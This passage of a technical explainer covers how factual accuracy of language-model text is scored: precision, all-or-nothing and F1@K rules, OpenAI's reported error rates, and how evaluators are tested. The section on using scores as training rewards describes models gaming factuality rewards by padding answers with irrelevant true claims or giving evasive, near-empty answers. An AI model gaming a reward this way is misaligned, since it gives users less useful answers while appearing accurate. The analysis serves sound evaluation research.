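A yes-or-no test on these papers would have been worthless, since a program that always answered "error" would score 100%. The localisation scores also have limitations. Filtering out the easy errors lowers the models' scores compared with an ordinary mixture, especially for GPT-5 and Gemini, which had already failed to find the errors they wrote themselves. A model could also lose credit for pointing out a genuine mistake in the original paper. Counting a success whenever the error is among ten listed passages measures only recall. A reviewer who used GPT-5's list might have to read nine sound passages to reach the faulty one, and in about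 61% of the papers the list wouldn't contain it.

These models all date from 2025, and later ones may do much better. But GPT-5.4 still missed most of the altered words in Iwamoto and colleagues' newspaper articles when it had no access to search.

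## Turning verdicts on claims into a score for a passage

Even if a checker judges every claim correctly, we still have to decide how to score the passage. Suppose one of 30 claims is false. The passage could score 96.7%, the share of its claims that are correct, or zero, because a strict editor would reject it for any error. The right score depends on what people will use the passage for.

### Four scoring rules

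Let *T* be the number of claims in a passage and *S* the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

*P* = *S* ÷ *T*.

The all-or-nothing rule, which LLM-Oasis uses, gives a passage 1 if *S* = *T* and 0 otherwise. The passage with one error in 30 claims gets 29/30, or 96.7%, under the first rule and 0 under this one.

Neither rule considers how much a passage tells the reader, so a single true sentence gets full marks from both. F1 at *K* adds a target of *K* supported claims. Recall here is the share of the target that the passage reaches, and F1 combines it with precision as before:

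*R* = min(1, *S* ÷ *K*)

F1@*K* = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0.

The passage of 30 claims has full recall and scores 98% with a target of 20, but scores 83% with a target of 40. Researchers often set the target, *K*, to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models, which makes the score depend on the group. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that using a different group changed F1@*K* by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Some versions of the score also define recall differently. Huang and Chen (2024) counted every claim towards the target in *FACTALIGN*, so a false claim raised recall as much as a true one.

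The fourth rule gives each claim a weight, *w*, and divides the weight of the supported claims by the weight of all the claims:

*P*ᵥᵥ = (sum of *w* over supported claims) ÷ (sum of *w* over all claims).

If the false claim in the passage is a tenfold overdose with a weight of 30, and the other 29 claims each have a weight of 1, the passage scores 29/59, or 49%. Weights can reflect how important a claim is to the subject or how serious an error is, and the two can differ. For example, Brazil's share of the Amazon rainforest is central to a passage about where the forest lies, but giving it as 59% instead of 60% would be a minor error.

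An average measures severity poorly because true claims dilute the errors. Adding 59 true claims to the passage would raise its score from 49% to 75% without making the overdose any less dangerous. Summing the penalties for errors, without dividing by the number of claims, avoids this problem.

### Ten errors in a hundred claims

Suppose two systems each write ten passages of ten claims. System A makes one error in every passage, while System B makes all ten of its errors in one passage.

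| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 90% | 90% |
| Average F1 at 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Passages without an error | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Precision is the right measure for someone collecting separate facts for a database, who has no reason to prefer either system. Someone who publishes passages without editing them should prefer System B, because nine of its passages are ready to print. The all-or-nothing rule captures this advantage, and it suits any text that people rely on as a whole, such as instructions for a patient leaving hospital. But a passage with one error and a passage with ten both score zero under this rule, so an editor who can correct passages before publication also needs the number of errors in each.

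Long passages also score badly under the all-or-nothing rule because their errors accumulate, as a checker's false alarms do. If 1% of claims are false and errors are independent, 90% of 10-claim passages contain no errors, but only 37% of 100-claim passages do. A fair comparison therefore needs passages of similar length and an accurate checker.

F1 at *K* is better for open questions, where the user wants detail and a short, safe answer would disappoint. Weights make sense when some errors do much more harm than others, provided someone sets them before seeing the verdicts.

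### OpenAI's figures per claim and per response

OpenAI reports error rates for both claims and whole responses, but the two don't always count the same errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how a language model with web access graded answers to prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. A claim counted as incorrect if it contained a minor or major error, while a response counted only if it contained a major one. The comparison covers two versions of GPT-5 and the models they replaced. OpenAI gives these figures, with browsing enabled:

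| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of responses containing any error is probably higher than the roughly 5% a reader might take from the first row. The reasoning version made about 7.5 claims per response. If every response were that long and the errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error of any kind. Clustering of errors would lower that figure, but the 4.8% excludes responses whose only errors are minor.

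The different definitions may also explain why flawed responses fell by 78% between o3 and GPT-5, while incorrect claims fell by 65%. If both figures covered the same errors, and those errors were independent, the share of flawed responses should have fallen by less than the share of incorrect claims. Major errors probably declined faster than minor ones, or became more concentrated in a few responses. The fast version of GPT-5 also made fewer claims than GPT-4o, so some of its improvement on whole responses may come from telling users less.

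The grader adds further uncertainty. When humans independently assessed claims, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the humans did.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The improvement per response can be smaller because a response that loses one error may still contain another. For example, suppose each response has 20 independent claims and the error rate per claim falls by a third, from 6% to 4%. The share of responses with an error then falls from 71% (1 − 0.94²⁰) to 56% (1 − 0.96²⁰), a reduction of only about 21%.

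| Claims per response | Flawed responses at 6% | Flawed responses at 4% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 27% | 18% | 31% |
| 20 | 71% | 56% | 21% |
| 50 | 95% | 87% | 9% |

The gap widened with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses are only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Taken literally, the 23% figure would mean that at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong. If OpenAI meant 23% less likely to be false, a fairly modest increase in claims per response could explain the gap. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per response and 4% of them were false. Cutting that error rate by 23% would reduce flawed responses by about 17% if length stayed the same. With 25 claims per response, the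 reduction would be only about 3%, though each response would contain about five more correct claims.

The results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. These prompts are harder than usual and may favour GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.4 made some of the flagged errors, the prompts cover more of its weak points than of GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI has also changed which errors it counts. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, again counts only major errors and describes the model as level with its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports a 30% relative fall in responses with errors, measured with search and maximum reasoning effort. The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 count any factual error, as do those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August. That card uses three sets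 of difficult prompts: those that call for many facts, those that users had flagged, and those on medical, legal and financial topics. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. Multiplying the reductions from successive cards would not give a meaningful total, because the prompts, definitions and baselines differ.

### When the score becomes a reward

Developers can also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any weakness in the scoring rule can then shape what the model writes.

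One way to find such weaknesses is to ask when adding a claim raises the expected score. If the score is precision, adding a claim raises it only when the claim's chance of being true is higher than the passage's current precision. A model that gets 90% of its claims right would therefore raise its expected score by dropping every claim it is only 80% sure of. Under the all-or-nothing rule, adding a claim can never raise the expected score.

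F1 at *K* has the opposite weakness, because it can reward adding claims that are probably false. Until a passage reaches its target, the formula simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current F1. For example, if eight of an answer's ten claims are supported and the target is 20, its F1 is 0.533. Adding a claim with a 40% chance of being true raises the expected F1 to 0.542.

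Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding factual precision alone made answers shorter and less detailed. When they rewarded detail as well, a model could fill its answer with correct facts that didn't address the question. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

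Their reward therefore has three parts:

reward = *S* ÷ (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μQ*.

The first part is close to precision. The second increases with each supported claim, but each one adds less than the one before. In the third, *Q* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. *λ* and *μ* are the weights for detail and quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

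The table applies several rules to three invented answers about Wildes. The padded answer has five claims about him and 15 about immigration law.

| Answer | Precision | First part of the reward | F1 at 20 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 5 of 5 supported | 100% | 0.83 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Long: 45 of 50 supported | 90% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Padded: 20 of 20 supported | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |

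The padded answer wins or ties under every rule, although three-quarters of it is irrelevant. Only the quality judgement could count against it, and that judgement is yes or no. Once an answer is good enough to beat the reference, more padding carries no penalty unless it makes the answer lose that comparison.

Chen and colleagues report that training with the full reward raised precision by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks. The answers also contained 23% more supported claims, and they were no less helpful according to a language-model judge.

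Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce those gains in a smaller experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues', and none gave a substantial improvement. They used only a tenth of the published amount of training for that method, so the result doesn't rule out gains from the full procedure.

They also examined "filler" claims, which are supported by evidence but irrelevant to the question. The reward for a biography rose with the number of filler claims in it. In the released settings *λ* is zero, but dividing by *T* + 1 instead of *T* still favours a longer answer when precision is the same. After training with this reward, 36% of the model's biographies contained filler.

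That finding shows that a model could exploit the reward, but not that this one learned to. Filler was at least as common in biographies from the other methods that produced long answers. Amatya and colleagues' counts imply that filler claims fell from about 1.4 per biography before training to 1.1 afterwards, though they rose slightly on general questions, from 4.0 to 4.4. The total reward stayed flat during training, which suggests that the model had not yet learned an effective way to raise it.

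The labels for filler are also imperfect. When Amatya and colleagues compared an automatic relevance filter with human judgements, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Treating filler as unsupported lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions, but because of the filter's errors, the true reductions are probably smaller.

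Another method in their comparison taught the model to answer very briefly. Its answers to general questions contained an average of 0.1 claims. Precision is undefined for an answer with no claims. Scoring such answers as zero gave the method an average precision of 10.1%, while leaving them out gave 78.1%. A precision score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of claims and the share of questions the model declined to answer.

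A binary reward avoids some of these problems by giving full credit only to a response that doesn't contradict the retrieved evidence. An extra true fact earns nothing, so there is no reason to add filler. But an evasive answer can also earn full credit, and a long answer rarely will. If a model gets 90% of its claims right and errors are independent, only 4% of its 30-claim answers will be free of errors. Some training methods compare several answers to the same question. With eight such answers, there is a 71% chance that every one contains an error. All eight then get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about which was better.

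Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared a binary reward with one based on the share of supported claims. For each of the four models they used, the two rewards gave F1 at *K* scores, averaged over five benchmarks, within 0.7 points of each other. Both raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to about 68, but left Qwen3-4B slightly below its original 60.6. F1 at *K* measures detail as well as accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which reward produced more error-free responses, which a binary reward is meant to encourage.

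Luo and colleagues' own method lets a model explore uncertain ideas in its reasoning, label each step as reliable or unreliable, and leave the unreliable material out of its answer. To make training examples, they had GPT-5 edit existing answers in this way, which raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. With further training, the method raised Qwen3-4B's F1 to 66.1. By contrast, training models to decline whole questions lowered F1 sharply, because a refusal contains no supported claims.

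### Claims that the evidence can't settle

An unverifiable claim counts as harmless if the scoring rule penalises only contradictions, but as false if the rule requires support. The choice of rule can affect the score more than the difference between two models does.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked up to ten claims from each sampled article. For GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. Leaving out the unsettled claims gives a precision of 97.1%, while counting them as failures gives 68.4%. (The researchers averaged the scores of separate articles, so the overall percentages don't combine exactly.)

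Under the all-or-nothing rule, if each article had ten independent claims, about 89% of articles would contain no refuted claim, but only about 2% would have support for every claim. Unsettled claims probably cluster in articles on obscure subjects, which would raise the second figure, but the choice between requiring no refuted claims and requiring support for every claim would still greatly change how accurate the encyclopedia looked.

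An unsettled claim may be true, and a better search can change the verdict. In Saeed and Razniewski's companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), one article describes the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six unsettled. A search of selected websites supported five of those six, which raised the supported share of the same text from 40% to 90%.

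The choice of source can also lower a score. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking of methods changed. Their human review found that the automatic checker had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably understated precision.

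Leaving unsettled claims out of the score is also risky, because a model could invent details too obscure for any source to mention and lose no precision. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that the unsettled claims in their study could be little-known facts or plausible inventions. Publishing separate figures for supported, refuted and unsettled claims keeps that uncertainty visible. If a single score is necessary, the score for a hospital leaflet should probably require support for every claim, while a system that searches a large archive for contradictions can set unsettled claims aside for a person to review.

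### Facts that the passage leaves out

Precision is calculated only from the claims a passage makes, so it doesn't penalize omissions such as the patients' ages in the drug-trial passage. F1 at *K* sets a target for the number of supported claims, but the passage could reach it with facts about the drug's packaging and still omit the ages.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace the target number with a list of facts that an answer should include. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the subject. Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. A fact's importance is then

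importance = *α* × relevance + *β* × salience,

where *α* and *β* determine how much each rating counts. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for the drug has three facts, and *α* and *β* are both ½:

| Fact | Relevance rating | Salience rating | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug halved deaths in a trial | 5 | 5 | 1 |
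| Everyone in the trial was under 40 | 5 | 4 | 0.875 |
| The tablets are white | 1 | 2 | 0.125 |

A passage that leaves out the patients' ages and one that leaves out the colour of the tablets each cover two of the three facts, so both have an unweighted recall of 67%. Weighted recall is 56% for the first and 94% for the second. A checker can therefore score an omission, but only if the retrieved documents contain the missing fact or caveat and the model that rates the facts rates it as important.

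Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do better on precision than on recall, and cover highly important facts better than the full list. The first conclusion holds for two of their three collections. The third, LongFact, asks for detailed answers on many subjects, and three of the six models had higher recall than precision on it. The precision figures also depend heavily on the retrieved documents. No model exceeded 15% precision on biographies, and the documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the failed claims.

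Their results on LongFact show that answers with more claims can cover more of the listed facts but have a smaller share of their claims supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the listed facts, the highest share of any model, but the evidence supported only 28.6% of its claims. GPT-4o-mini made about 38 claims per answer and covered 42.6% of the facts, with 38.6% of its claims supported.

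## Testing the evaluator

Passage scores depend on an evaluator's verdicts, so someone has to test the evaluator too. An overall figure doesn't show why an evaluator passes the Peru passage. To separate the possible causes, a tester can present the same claim several times, changing one thing at a time.

### One claim in several settings

Suppose testers collect several hundred false claims, such as "Most of the Amazon rainforest lies in Peru," and write a matching true version of each, such as "Most of the Amazon rainforest lies in Brazil." They present both versions alone, then with evidence that settles them. They then provide the same evidence but place each claim in two accurate passages of equal length, one on the same subject and one on a different subject, such as the history of the piano.

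In both passages, the testers mark the claim and ask the evaluator only about it. Without the mark, a sentence about the Amazon would stand out among sentences about pianos even if it were true. The testers then remove the marks from the Amazon passages and ask whether each contains an error. Finally, they ask for a summary and record whether the evaluator objects to the claim. The table shows invented results for one evaluator.

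| What the evaluator receives | False versions flagged | True versions unflagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Claim with evidence | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Claim marked in piano passage | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Claim marked in Amazon passage | 82% | 96% | 89% |
| Amazon passage, asked to find any error | 70% | 76% | 73% |
| Amazon passage, asked for a summary | 24% | 98% | 61% |

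Providing evidence raises the score by 19 points, so this evaluator lacks knowledge but reads evidence well. Adding extra text lowers the score by only one point, but text on the same subject lowers it by another four. The evaluator then misses more false claims and raises fewer false alarms, so the related sentences seem to make it more likely to accept a claim. Removing the marks leaves the evaluator with about eight claims to judge and lowers its score by 16 points. In summaries, it rarely objects to anything, although it can find most of the errors when asked.

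Other versions of the test can vary the number of claims, to measure how fast false alarms accumulate, and the position of the false sentence, to see whether the evaluator misses more errors in some parts of the passage. Detection can also depend on the kind of error. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o plant one small error in each of 646 medical answers. One evaluator caught 82.4% of reversed comparisons ("lower" for "higher") and 76.5% of wrong numbers, but only 58.8% of negation errors, such as "without head injuries" for "with head injuries". Reversed comparisons made up 3% of the collection, so the 82.4% figure comes from about 20 cases at most.

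Testers should also vary the quality of the evidence. Kwok and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen3-4B a correct source passage, a retrieved one, none at all, or a wrong one. Macro-F1 was 68% to 91% with correct or successfully retrieved evidence, 57% to 60% with none, and as low as about 35% with the wrong passage. They conclude that the wrong passage misled the models. But the wrong passages shared little vocabulary with the questions, so a model might have rejected both true and false answers as unsupported, and an evaluator that gives every answer the same verdict scores 33.3% on this test. Separate figures for true and false answers would show which explanation is correct.

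An evaluator's instructions can change its test results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two models found 22.2% of 145 manuscript errors when told to verify what they were reviewing, up from 12.1% without that instruction. Testing them on a matched set of sound statements would show whether false alarms also rose. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) warns that numbers in a prompt can distort scores based on how many errors a model lists. In that study, 21% of the 18,182 error descriptions matched no words in the passage.

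The test also has to be large enough. With 100 false claims, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, which would hide the four-point effect in the invented example. With 1,000 claims, the margin is about 2.5 points. Reusing the same claims in every setting also helps, because it keeps the mix of easy and hard claims constant.

### How often an alarm is right

A matched test contains equal numbers of true and false versions. Most real collections contain far more accurate passages than flawed ones, and this changes the share of alarms that are right:

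precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)].

The table applies this to 1,000 passages and an evaluator with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| Flawed passages | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Cleared passages that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 in 5 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 6% |
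| 1 in 20 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 0.3% |

The evaluator's balanced accuracy is 80% in every row. Its precision is also 80% on a balanced test set, but only because half of those passages are flawed. In a collection of 1,000 passages where 50 are flawed, false alarms far outnumber correct ones and precision falls to 17%. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 21%, whereas 95% specificity would raise it to 46%. Even without these improvements, the evaluator is still useful for deciding which passages to leave alone, since only 1.3% of those it clears are flawed, compared with 5% of the whole collection.

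*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes the same problem in economic data. One detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two pools where at least 82% of the items were genuine. On a pool where 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicts.

Conferences face this problem when they screen papers for invented references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested language models on a collection in which more than half the references were faulty. The last column gives the precision that follows from the models' error rates if only 2% of references are faulty, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic.

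| Model | Faulty references flagged | Sound references flagged | F1 on the test | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.89 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.73 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.63 | 16% |

Gemini has the lowest F1 of the three and the highest precision at 2%, but it misses more than half of the faulty references. The false-alarm rates aren't stable. Rewording the prompt changed them by 10 to 37 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September.

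A useful report gives sensitivity and specificity separately, with margins of error, the prompt and the date. It should also give precision for a range of plausible prevalences, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for fraud detectors. AUC can't replace these precision figures, because it doesn't change with prevalence.

A range is necessary because prevalence is hard to measure. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) estimated that 1.7% of facts from a knowledge graph were wrong using one set of labels, and 4.2% using labels from GPT-5. The evaluator with 80% sensitivity and specificity would have about 6% precision at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one. The alarm rate can't be used as the prevalence, since this evaluator flags 23% of passages when only 5% are flawed. One can correct for the expected false alarms, (23% − 20%) ÷ (80% − 20%) = 5%, but a small error in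 the assumed specificity would distort the result.

### Planted and natural errors

These calculations assume that the evaluator catches real errors as reliably as it catches the ones in the test. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish natural errors, which arise in ordinary use, from errors that researchers plant and errors that models make under conditions designed to provoke them. They argue that a score depends on both the evaluator and the benchmark, so it may not hold on another benchmark.

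The mistakes people make can differ from the ones researchers plant. Iwamoto and colleagues classified 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. About half fixed a wrong word, often a name, and a third fixed a wrong number. In 49 cases, about a fifth of the total, the writer had chosen the wrong characters for a word with the same pronunciation, changed the number of digits (two tons for 20,000 tons) or used the wrong unit or period (a barrel for a gallon). The researchers found only one mistake of these kinds among 620 false answers from two collections of language-model errors, so a test based on those collections would barely cover them.

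GPT-5.4's word-level F1 was 52.0% on errors that Iwamoto and colleagues planted and 16.9% on 147 real errors. The real errors came from published corrections, which leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Editors had presumably caught many easier mistakes before publication, so the real errors may be harder to find than those in a typical draft.

If a test has the right kinds of error in the wrong proportions, the tester can reweight the results. An evaluator that catches 90% of wrong numbers and 40% of wrong names scores 65% on a test with equal numbers of each. If four in five errors were wrong names, it would catch 50%.

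In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues looked for errors that nobody had planted. Their system, CLAIRE, takes a fact from Wikipedia, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it, and shows a person what it finds. It reported 44 possible contradictions among 700 randomly chosen facts. People confirmed 23 of them, which is 3.3% of the 700 facts (±1.7 percentage points). The true rate is probably higher, since CLAIRE may have missed some.

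In one example, a Wikipedia table lists the title Duke of Châtellerault as dating from 1492, but elsewhere Wikipedia says the first duke was born that year and received the title in 1515. Either statement could be wrong, so the 3.3% is not an estimate of how many facts are false.

Of 331 Wikipedia contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected, 54.7% were numerical, and 23.0% involved a difference of one, often in a year. GPT-4 was instructed not to change dates or numbers for LLM-Oasis, so a high score on LLM-Oasis is little evidence that an evaluator can detect numerical contradictions, the most common kind in Wikipedia.

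The best automatic system had an AUC of only 75.1% on the test set, but eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. The articles they worked on were known to contain several inconsistencies, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

Training on planted errors can also help an evaluator find natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors trained only on errors that a language model planted in peer reviews of scientific papers. One detector found all 20 natural errors in 1,161 other reviews. It also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so only 7% of its flags were correct. Because the test included only 20 natural errors, the detector's true sensitivity could be as low as 83%.

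### Clues in the wording and filtered errors

An evaluator may recognise a planted error from the writing without checking any facts. MedHallu, a medical dataset, pairs true answers written by people with false ones written by a language model. Kwok and colleagues found that a program using only surface features of the text told them apart 80% to 88% of the time. In *MedFabric*, GPT-4o wrote both versions and kept them nearly identical. The same approach scored 31% to 56% there.

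Length can also be a clue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that an answer's length often predicted errors as accurately as more sophisticated methods did. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular collection, by comparing only the wording of false answers and reference answers. An evaluator wouldn't normally have the reference answer, but four of the six collections they studied put it in the prompt.

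Having one model write both versions, as in LLM-Oasis, removes the difference between authors. But the false version can still contain traces of the extra editing. One control is to train a small classifier on the texts alone and test it on new subjects. If it does better than chance, the wording partly reveals which version is false.

Another control is to have a different model write the errors. The *HalluPeer* detectors learned from errors written by Qwen3-32B, and their F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average when Mistral or Llama models wrote the errors instead. That is reassuring, but all three models followed the same procedure and may produce similar errors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found a larger effect for invented references. A classifier using only the reference text had an AUC of 0.876, which fell to 0.834 on references from models missing from its training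 data.

*FLAWS* discarded planted errors that a model caught, which creates a different bias. Suppose models A and B each catch 700 of 1,000 errors, and the test keeps only the 300 that A missed. If B catches 120 of those, B scores 40% on the filtered test and A scores about zero, although both scored 70% on the full set.

Filtering also raises the share of faulty test items. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 "errors" are actually true. A model that misses 30% of the 950 real errors will pass 285 of them, along with all 50 true statements. The true statements' share then rises from 5% of the original set to 15% of the filtered one.

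Kwok and colleagues kept only errors that a language-model judge had failed to detect. Annotators reviewed a sample of 120, confirming 85.8% as factual errors and classing the rest as unsupported additions, which the filter may have made more common. To check whether the errors were also hard for other models, the researchers showed two Qwen3 models each pair of answers in both orders and asked them to pick the false one. The models chose correctly in both orders for 37.6% and 41.2% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The errors were therefore hard for these models too, but both belong to the same family and neither is among the strongest available.

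### Wrong and disputed labels

Incorrect labels can change which evaluator looks best. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 claims and documents from 14 benchmarks. Four language models judged them, and people reviewed 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the label and gave convincing reasons. The reviewers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). One ambiguous case depended on whether a reader should know that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football team.

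Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine other models again. The table shows the top five.

| Model | Macro-F1 before | Rank before | Macro-F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% | 1 | 86.0% | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4% | 2 | 81.2% | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7% | 3 | 85.4% | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8% | 4 | 82.9% | 3 |
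| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7% | 5 | 81.7% | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second place to fifth. The cleaning may have put it at a disadvantage. People reviewed a label only if at least one of four general-purpose language models had flagged it, so wrong labels that none of them flagged stayed in the test. The four models weren't in the ranking, but evaluators with similar reasoning probably benefited. The combined 16% is also not the error rate of the original benchmarks, because the researchers had already removed about 45% of the examples as unverifiable or too easy.

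The source behind the labels can be inconsistent too. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia content contradicts 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS labels as supported. An evaluator that finds the contradiction and rejects the claim is marked wrong. The risk is greater for passages, because each contains several claims. If 3.3% of facts are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia and these are spread at random, about 24% of "accurate" eight-claim passages will contain at least one. Testers who count false alarms on Wikipedia passages should therefore have someone review a sample of those alarms.

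### Do scores follow the amount of damage?

Some users want to know how inaccurate a text is, so a test can also check whether an evaluator's score falls as errors accumulate. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (2025), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues had a language model write five versions of each answer to 100 questions, ranging from an accurate paraphrase to one with most of the main facts wrong. They then measured the correlation between the level of error and the evaluator's score, where −1 is ideal.

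RAGAS, which splits an answer into claims and compares them with a reference answer, had a correlation of −0.87 using GPT-4o-mini. Six open-weights models that judged answers directly had correlations from −0.62 to −0.74. Llama 3.3 70B allows a fairer comparison because the researchers used it both ways. Its correlation was −0.74 when it judged answers directly and −0.83 when it split the text into claims for a smaller model to check.

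This advantage may not carry over to finding a single error. An evaluator that follows the all-or-nothing rule perfectly would score the five versions 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Its scores would have a correlation of −0.71 with the level of damage, no better than the stronger judges' correlations, even though it never makes a mistake. For passage-level evaluation, the comparison between the accurate version and the least damaged of the other four matters most.

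The damaged versions can also contain accidental clues. The least damaged version of one answer about American independence moves the Declaration's adoption from July 4 to August 5, but still says that Congress had voted for independence two days earlier, on July 2. An evaluator could spot the error from the conflicting dates without knowing any history.

### What single-claim tests are good for

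Single-claim tests take less time than passage tests. Seo and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per example, so eight claims would take over half an hour. Single-claim tests aren't always more reliably labeled, since the wrong and ambiguous labels in that study came from tests of separate statements. They make failures easier to diagnose only when the fault lies in judging a claim. Testing the Peru claim alone, with the right evidence supplied, can reveal that fault, but an evaluator that passes this test may still miss the error in a passage.

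Single-claim tests are especially useful for pipelines that check claims separately, because these pipelines need very high specificity. To clear nine out of ten accurate eight-claim passages, a pipeline must flag fewer than 1.3% of true claims. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 230 true claims with no false alarms, which is practical when the claims are short and the evidence is known. Developers can rerun such a test after every change and save passage tests, which take more resources, for versions they are considering for release.
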